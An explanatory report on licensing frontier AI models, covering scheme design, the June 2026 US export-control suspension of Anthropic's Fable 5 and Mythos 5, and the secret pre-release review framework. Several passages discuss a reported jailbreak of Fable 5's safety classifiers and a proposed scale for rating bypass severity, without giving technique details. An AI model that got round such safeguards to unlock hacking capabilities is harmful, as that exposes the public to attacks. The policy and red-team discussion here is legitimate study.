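# Licensing access to frontier AI models: design, delays and exemptions

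## What does it mean to license access to a frontier AI model?

A licence, or permit, is an authority's permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Governments license the sale of medicines, the running of nuclear reactors and the export of arms. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability available. If access to one is licensed, the developer may not release it, or a customer may not use it, until an authority agrees.

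Support for licensing comes largely from people who think the worst harms from frontier models would be too severe to remedy afterwards. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), written by a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, makes that case but also warns that sprawling rules could entrench a few powerful companies or halt progress unnecessarily. Others object to licensing in principle. Ball (2025) and a co-author describe a rival camp that would regulate what people do with models and leave developers free to experiment. The James Madison Institute, an advocacy think tank, worries that a government with the power to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and that concessions first sought in the public interest can turn into limits on speech. The strength of these objections depends a good deal on how the scheme is designed.

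### The default

A licence requires a developer to get an authority's approval before releasing a model, so the model stays unreleased if the authority does not act on the application. This distinguishes licensing from most other ways of regulating AI, which let the developer go ahead unless the authority intervenes.

Registration requires a developer to enter its name, and usually its model, on an official list. The authority learns who is building what but cannot reject a complete entry. Notification requires a developer to tell the authority about an event, such as a planned release or a serious accident. Several American states have passed laws imposing lighter duties like these. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, and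 Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. A developer can meet all of these duties without official consent.

In voluntary testing, a developer chooses whether to give examiners access to its model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up testing that is formally voluntary. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for up to 30 days of government access before wider sharing and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that a programme isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies that decline.

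Liability lets a developer release a model without prior approval, but makes the developer pay for harm later. The prospect of paying can make a company more careful in advance, but it does little about a harm that is larger than the company's assets or that nobody can trace to its source.

A power to stop a model also falls short of a licence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A release would remain lawful until the Secretary acted, so the government would have to act first and justify the suspension. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a developer that fears a suspension may well ask the government before it releases a model.

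Whether a developer may proceed if the authority has not answered is a more reliable test of licensing than what the system is called, because the terms "registration" and "licensing" overlap. The James Madison Institute says that a registration process in China has turned into a licensing regime, and that the government holds a veto over the AI products its citizens can use. Smith describes licensing as a system in which developers "register" with a body that then imposes practices on them.

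### What an authority can license

A release licence permits a developer to make a model available, while an access licence permits a particular person or organisation to use it. A release licence may not let everyone use the model. For example, an authority might let a developer release a model only to trusted partners, meaning organisations approved to use a model that others may not use. Each new partner then needs a separate decision.

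Governments can separately license the transfer of a model to foreign persons, usually through export controls. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". When the US government restricted two models in June 2026, its directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including the developer's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Any such rule requires a company to find out its users' citizenship, which few online services have had reason to do.

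An authority can also license possession of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's involvement.

Some proposals would license stages before a model's release, or license the company itself. Smith divides the process into hardware, training and deployment. In his example, Microsoft would get a licence for a data centre, OpenAI would get one to train a model there, and OpenAI would apply again before offering the model to customers. He wants licensing to start early because a rival state could steal a model from an insecure computing cluster before any release licence applied. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a training licence for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, AI companies worth $1 billion or more would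 need a charter from Congress and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority, with reapproval every ten years, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

### Use over a network and possession of the weights

Most people who use a frontier model have API access, meaning that they use it over a network while the developer keeps the weights. They send a request to the developer's computers, which run the model and return only the answer. The developer can therefore check who is asking, filter the request, keep a log and close the account.

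This makes withdrawal quick. Anthropic received the June directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and announced the same day that it was removing both models for all users. It said it had deployed one of them to hundreds of millions of people. The case also shows that withdrawal can be imprecise, since the directive named only foreign nationals but everyone lost access. Closing an account also doesn't recover what the model has already produced, so a user who has obtained working attack code keeps it.

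A model's weights are computer files. Smith points out that once a developer publishes them, as Meta did with its Llama models, anyone can download or modify them. An authority can order the developer to take the files down, but the copies remain, and their holders can run them on their own machines without going through the developer's filters. With further training, they may also be able to remove the safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks). The authority can still threaten the holders with penalties or seize their equipment if it can find them. The hardware needed to run a very large model is too expensive for some of them, but not for a state or a well-funded criminal group.

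Nearly all the checks in a licence for weights therefore have to come before the first transfer, and a mistake at that point is close to permanent. Even a scheme that covers only API access should include security requirements, because a thief who copies the weights has access that can't be revoked. Smith would make licences depend on access controls, programmes against insider threats and hardware protection for the weights.

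### The parts of a scheme

Whatever an authority licenses, the design has to settle the same nine matters:

- The trigger is the test that brings a model, a user or a transaction under the scheme.
- The applicant is whoever must ask for permission, which may be a developer, an organisation or an individual.
- The decision-maker is the official or body with power to grant or refuse it.
- The criteria are the grounds on which the decision-maker must decide.
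- The deadline fixes how long the decision may take and what follows if nobody meets it.
- Conditions are duties that the holder accepts along with the permission, such as keeping logs.
- Exemptions lift the requirement, either for a whole class of transactions through a published rule (a licence exception) or for one named applicant by individual decision (a case-by-case exemption).
- Revocation is the power to take a licence back.
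- Appeal is the route by which a disappointed applicant gets someone else to look at the decision.

The trigger for licensing is hard to define. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses definitions based on technical inputs, measured capability and the context of deployment. Computing power is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough proxy for danger. Capability is closer to what regulators care about, but somebody has to design the tests and keep them up to date. If the tests are secret, developers may not know whether the rule applies to them. For that reason, Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests pairing classified tests with a public screen based on computing power or capability.

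Criteria are also weak because they depend on the science of AI evaluation, which Smith called "very much in its infancy" in early 2024. Smith noted that leading developers were still discovering new capabilities in models after deploying them. A decision made on release day therefore rests on incomplete knowledge, which is the main argument for conditions that continue after release, such as monitoring a model's inputs and outputs.

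The American AI Security Act, a pending bill introduced on 10 November 2026, combines several of these parts. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release and again after substantial modification, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a model for capabilities that assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway, under a rule known as deemed approval. This rule brings the scheme close to notification with a waiting period, except that an agency that acts in time can impose terms.

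A requirement can also be binding when most parts of a licensing system are missing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the June directive was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. Anthropic, which supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

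### A hospital applies

A hypothetical rural hospital has a security team of four. Its infusion pumps and patient records run on old software, and the team wants a model with strong hacking ability to find the flaws before criminals do. Such an applicant is plausible because Executive Order 14409 directs officials to ease access to covered frontier models, where appropriate, for operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals.

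In government tests, the model broke into simulated networks more often than the scheme's threshold allows, so each user of the full version needs an access licence. The developer may still offer everyone a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The hospital applies for the licence and names its four analysts. One of them is a Canadian citizen, and if the scheme also controls transfers to foreign persons, she may need a separate permission to use the same tool as her colleagues.

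A federal licensing office makes the decision based on whether the applicant controls the systems it wants to test, whether the analysts are who they claim to be, and whether the hospital can protect its accounts. On the eighth working day, a reviewer notices that the pumps belong to a leasing company and asks for that company's written consent.

The office has 20 working days to decide. On day 12 the pump manufacturer announces a serious flaw. The team now urgently needs the model and does not have it, while attackers, who don't apply for licenses, use whatever tools they can get. With deemed approval, the team could start on day 21 even if the office had not finished its review. Without it, the team has to wait until the office decides. Deemed approval therefore shifts the risk of a slow office from the hospital and its patients to the public.

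An exemption might have avoided the wait. Under a licence exception for hospitals that scan their own equipment, the team would have started at once. For a case-by-case exemption, somebody would have had to reach an official and persuade him, and a large hospital group with lawyers in Washington would probably do that sooner than a rural hospital.

The licence arrives on day 19. It lasts a year, covers the named analysts and the hospital's own network, and requires the team to keep logs and report serious flaws to manufacturers. In the fifth month, the logs show that someone has used a hospital account to probe a neighbouring clinic. The office revokes the licence, and the developer closes the account that afternoon. If the hospital had held the weights, the office could have ordered it to delete them, but would have had to rely on the hospital's word that it had done so.

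The hospital appeals, explaining that an analyst was helping the clinic at the clinic's request. A review panel outside the office accepts this explanation after six weeks. The ruling may matter less to the hospital than whether the account stayed closed during those six weeks.

### The position in December 2026

The United States has no statute that licenses AI models. Several bills in Congress would mandate evaluations before deployment or create powers to suspend a model, but none has become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that one sponsor was still reworking the FRONTIER Act. But the government has required a licence once, in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also reviews new models before release under Executive Order 14409. The White House finalised the framework for these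 reviews in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The newest federal step is voluntary. On 3 December, officials and six companies set dates for internal controls and outside auditors under an existing accord, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

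## What happened when the United States required a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The United States has required a licence for a frontier model only once, and the requirement lasted eighteen days. The Commerce Department imposed it on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For the first two weeks, no customer could use either model. The department then narrowed the requirement and withdrew it on 30 June, so customers got the models back without anyone needing a licence.

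### Release and recall

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong protections against hacking requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer protections, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

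Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Even so, a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved the deployment.

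On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the company had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The requirement applied to sending a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It would stand until a further letter changed it. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* by the law firm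 Spencer Fane.

Officials call this kind of order an "is-informed letter". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specific transactions. A letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a regulation normally needs. BIS has sent them fairly regularly to semiconductor companies about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national.

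### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The rule depended on a person's legal status, which a developer can't infer from location. If Anthropic had blocked internet addresses outside the United States, it would have needlessly cut off an American on holiday in Paris while still serving a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, who counted as foreign. To comply precisely, it would have had to establish each user's citizenship or permanent residence, and it said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

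Business customers made the problem harder because a company may build a model into internal tools or autonomous agents that send it requests automatically, so a foreign employee can use the model without logging in to it. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig describe this difficulty in Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The developer usually sees a corporate account and cannot tell who is behind a request. Anthropic had an evening to act and risked criminal penalties, and a complete shutdown was the only response that clearly complied.

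The order also applied to Anthropic's own staff. Three days after it was issued, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq (2026). With that data, it could cut off fewer users if it received a similar order.

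### The dispute over the bypass

Lutnick's letter gave few facts. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The immediate cause of the letter was a report by Amazon researchers that they had found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable 5's safeguards.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the bypass, that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He also said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and described the order as a reluctant last resort. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer sets out the reasoning for acting so quickly: if officials believe a bypass could give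 foreign persons dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This reasoning has some force, because a developer can restore a suspended model but cannot take back the answers it has already given.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, and said on 12 June that the flaws it surfaced were minor and previously known. By 30 June the company had run the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The Amazon report also demonstrated how one flaw could be exploited, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, foreign intelligence services could have got everything in the report from other models on the day of the order.

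Anthropic also explained why a bypass can work without reaching anything dangerous. Small automated systems called classifiers block requests that look harmful. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, and it made this margin unusually wide for Fable 5. A narrow bypass may therefore unlock only something the company had blocked as a precaution. A "universal" bypass is much more serious because it would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said nobody had found one in thousands of hours of testing, but it expected that somebody eventually would.

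The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests addressed what the reported bypass had produced. The government could still worry about what the next bypass would produce, because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards also powers Mythos 5. But that worry applies to any capable model with imperfect safeguards, and Anthropic argued that the government's standard would halt new releases across the industry. On 18 June, four members of the U.S. House asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

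Outside specialists mostly sided with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the response "seems way out of line" with the research report. Some of the signatories presumably had an interest in the outcome because they wanted the models for their own defensive work. The comparison with other models also comes from an interested party, Anthropic, but the government never published its own technical evidence to counter it. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as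 inadequate two weeks earlier.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Under its main terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government cleared each organisation together with its staff, so nobody had to check individual employees' nationalities.

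The second letter left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards and Anthropic had made Fable 5 safe enough for the public. This order makes sense if the danger depends on who uses a model as well as on the model itself, since officials could vet a hundred or so organisations but had no way to vet Fable 5's users. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

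The third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the requirement for both models. Lutnick posted its wording online and cited a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported. Spencer Fane lists three commitments by Anthropic that the letter identifies:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
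- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future model releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed. As reported, the commitments include no deadlines or measurable targets, so it would be hard for Anthropic to prove that it had kept them. The second commitment also covers models that Anthropic had not yet built.

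Anthropic also changed Fable 5. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only ordinary defensive work, which would mean that users gave up some usefulness for a small gain in safety. The trade looks much better if the government's view of the bypass is right.

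On the day the controls ended, Anthropic published a longer set of promises. It would give designated agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the government's evaluators. It would also share new safeguards and threat reports, provide computing power for government research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Some of these promises continued earlier cooperation. It isn't clear how many the government had demanded, and only the three commitments in Lutnick's letter have a documented link to the withdrawal of the controls.

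Anthropic also proposed a way to score the severity of a bypass, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much more the bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily someone could find the technique. A scale like this would have been useful on 12 June, when the company and the government had no agreed level of severity that justified a recall.

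Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. When the licence requirement ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It continued to coordinate with the government over access for the other domestic and international partners in Project Glasswing, although the law no longer required a licence for any of them. In September Lutnick said that the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

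### Conflicting accounts of the dates and models

Several published accounts get the chronology wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* counts 19 days from the order to its withdrawal, but the order was issued on 12 June and withdrawn on 30 June, 18 days later. Five senators also give 18 days in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Fable 5 came back 19 days after the order. Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq (2026) puts the second letter one week after the first, although the dates it gives are two weeks apart.

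A more consequential mistake is in the article that reported the privacy policy change, which dates the release of Mythos 5 to April. In April, Anthropic shared an earlier model, Mythos Preview, with a limited group. Fortune (2026) distinguishes that release from the June release of Mythos 5. Headlines such as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) could lead readers to think that partners lost access to the earlier model too.

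The June letter, as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, imposed its licence requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Anthropic said the same day that access to all its other models would continue. Partners who had Mythos Preview could therefore lawfully keep using it. Neither document shows how many did, so claims that particular partners kept or lost it need separate evidence.

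### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind American controls on civilian technology with military uses. That section authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

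The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read section 4817(b)(2) as requiring before officials identify a technology as subject to control. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered part of the question at a hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). His answer is easier to defend if Commerce can impose an interim control before it formally identifies a technology. If it cannot, the department skipped a step that Congress included to make it consult others.

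The other provision is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Mayer Brown lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for such a finding. But they call it unprecedented to base a worldwide requirement on this rule and apply it to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

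The worldwide risk of diversion might justify controls on customers in friendly countries whom Anthropic can't identify, since someone in Beijing can use an account that a colleague opened in Singapore. It is a much weaker reason to ban a vetted British employee at Anthropic's own office. The second letter dropped that part of the requirement for Mythos 5 but kept it for Fable 5.

Both provisions also depend on the EAR controlling models. This is fairly easy to accept for weights, which a person can copy and send. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put certain weights on the control list, but the Trump administration moved to rescind it in May 2025. The letter to Anthropic named the models themselves. According to Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq, this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

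### Is API access an export?

The hardest step in the government's case is showing that the June letter covers foreign users. When a person in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, only the question and the answer cross the border. The letter covers that person only if the exchange counts as an export or transfer of the model. It covers a Canadian in Seattle only if the exchange counts as a deemed export, a term the EAR limits to releases of technology or source code.

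BIS has given formal advice on cloud computing three times, and the advice mostly conflicts with the letter. In the first opinion, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet fell outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that such a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. Seventeen years later, Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it did not know its customers' nationalities.

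The 2009 opinion did say that a provider that exports nothing may need a licence in one situation, when it knows its service will directly assist certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. BIS can apply this restriction without treating the service as an export, because it covers a harmful use of the service. However, the restriction did not mention cyberattacks, and it depends on the provider knowing what the user is doing.

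The second opinion, dated 11 January 2011, appears in BIS's *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". Later that year, Nixon Peabody warned clients in *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) that the first two opinions addressed only a limited range of situations and placed the burden of compliance on the user. Mayer Brown nevertheless treats all three opinions as consistently holding that remote access to software is not an export, or a deemed export, unless technology or source code is transferred.

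The third is the closest to an AI model. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with customers who run an application on the provider's server without downloading it. They send data to the server and get processed data back. BIS found that "there is no export of software", even when foreign governments use controlled encryption software this way. API access to Fable 5 works in almost the same way.

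But BIS also wrote that there "may be export of technology in this context", without saying when. This gives the government its best argument. The program in the 2014 opinion processes data the user sent, while a frontier model can give users information they never had, such as working attack code. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might themselves be "technology", because the EAR defines that term to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably include tools for cyberattacks.

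On this theory, Anthropic exports individual answers, most of which would need no licence. A summary of a contract, for example, reveals nothing about a controlled item. The Harvard essay therefore expresses doubt that the theory can support the letter, which covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help to build. The government could respond that it had to block all access because the filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the bypass.

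Commerce might also argue that access could let someone slowly take a model's technology through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, yet the EAR's definition of a deemed export leaves out finished programs. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that merely theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Both points suggest that a technology has not been handed over just because someone could extract it.

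The advisory opinions don't settle the matter. Each is a letter to one applicant about the facts in its request, and BIS warned in the 2009 opinion that different facts may bring different obligations. BIS could reasonably conclude that frontier models are different enough to need a new interpretation. But companies have relied on the old one for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when the June letter went out. BIS should explain a change that large, but in Mayer Brown's reading, it simply assumed in the letter that it had the power to regulate remote access.

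The legal support is therefore strongest for controlling the weights, and so for restricting employees who handle them directly, but weak for restricting the far larger number of people who only use a model over a network. A customer had sued on these grounds by 23 June, but no court ruled on whether the order was lawful in the eighteen days it was in force.

Commerce had other options, but each had problems. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the Harvard essay notes that the law behind them protects "informational materials" and that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control based on the technical features that make a model dangerous. All developers would then at least know which models were covered, but publishing the control would take longer than sending a letter and would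 still leave open whether remote access is an export.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the letter, the House of Representatives had voted to give Commerce the power that the letter seemed to depend on. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can control, alongside exports and transfers. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* covers a foreign person's access to an item through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is, if the Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

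The bill's supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, but their explanation of the existing law applies equally to models. Mike Lawler, the sponsor, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, 2026). Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that the laws "do not explicitly cover" it. The vote doesn't prove that Commerce lacked the power, because Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt. But the debate strongly suggests that members didn't think Commerce already had it.

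If the bill became law, it would largely settle the question of API access in the government's favour, though Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item under its jurisdiction. The bill would not necessarily prevent another worldwide order. Michael Baumgartner, a supporter, told the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition that passed refers to any "foreign person". That definition could also cover a foreign national inside the United States who connects to a server in another state.

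The bill would require the department to keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but would not let them veto those regulations. It is unclear whether this duty would cover a letter addressed to one company, because BIS does not issue such letters as regulations.

The House bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. The committee also has a companion bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 3519* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in December 2025. One of the Democrats, Christopher Coons, also signed the August letter from five senators asking the administration to identify the legal authority for restrictions like those of June.

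## Is the US review of new models before release a licence in practice?

On paper, the review is not a licence, because developers may decline it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites them to show the government their most capable models before release, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. In practice, OpenAI held back the public launch of GPT-5.6 that same month at the government's request, and officials later gave it a "green light". It is hard to tell whether that was a one-off, because the White House has not published the rules of the review.

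### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to build two things. The first is a classified benchmarking process that measures how good a model is at hacking and related tasks. Officials use it to set a threshold, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final word to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen would apparently not be covered on that ground alone.

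The other is a voluntary framework that sets out how developers take part. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose trusted partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". A model could therefore spend 30 days with the government and then more time with partners before ordinary customers get it, and the order does not limit that second stage. An unsigned draft had set the government's period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

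The order lacks most of the parts of a licensing scheme. It contains no form of approval or refusal, no test of whether a model is safe enough to release, and no penalty for a developer that does not take part. It does not stop a developer from releasing a covered model on day 31, or without any review. Section 3(c) also disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

That disclaimer means that section 3 gives officials no new power to require licences, but agencies can still use powers they already have under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's later actions "a stark contradiction" of the order. This is a fair complaint about policy, but Commerce did not breach the order's text when it used export law against Anthropic.

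Companies can't opt out of one part of the scheme, the NSA's oversight, because the agency has to build and maintain its benchmark whether or not they take part, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The agency could presumably test a model that is already on sale, but the review would then come after release.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Before the framework was finished, the government asked OpenAI to delay a launch. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. The Center for American Progress quotes a company statement saying that OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and was limiting the launch at their request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the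 administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The request therefore delayed general access by at least 12 days.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the preview. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) describes a request that access be approved customer by customer, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) refers to entities "vetted by the federal government". The arrangement was closer to notification if OpenAI chose the partners and sent officials a list, but if officials could remove names from that list, each customer needed something very like an access licence.

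The request also went further than the order. Section 3 provides for early government access and for help in choosing partners, but it doesn't mention asking a developer to postpone a public launch. OpenAI agreed to a delay that the order doesn't require of developers who join its voluntary framework.

The order doesn't require companies to disclose that they took part in the review or what the tests found, so later models may have gone through it without the public knowing.

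### Who has read the framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, White House staff went over it with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that companies without an invitation did not know what the framework contained.

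The order requires secrecy for the benchmark, but it requires neither secrecy nor publication for the framework. An official explained the decision not to publish the framework by telling Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details of the rules. Reports conflict on when the leading labs first saw them. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that those three and Meta had not seen details before the August meeting. Both reports could be right if the companies saw a draft but not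 the final version. Either way, three of the companies under review helped shape the rules, and most of their smaller competitors have not read them.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. But according to Axios, the August meetings covered open-source models, and staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive supports open-source AI, attended.

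The White House had yet to publish the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or whether it prevents a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. In mid-November MeriTalk still described the review as voluntary and did not mention the framework being published. The rules may change before outsiders see them. On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

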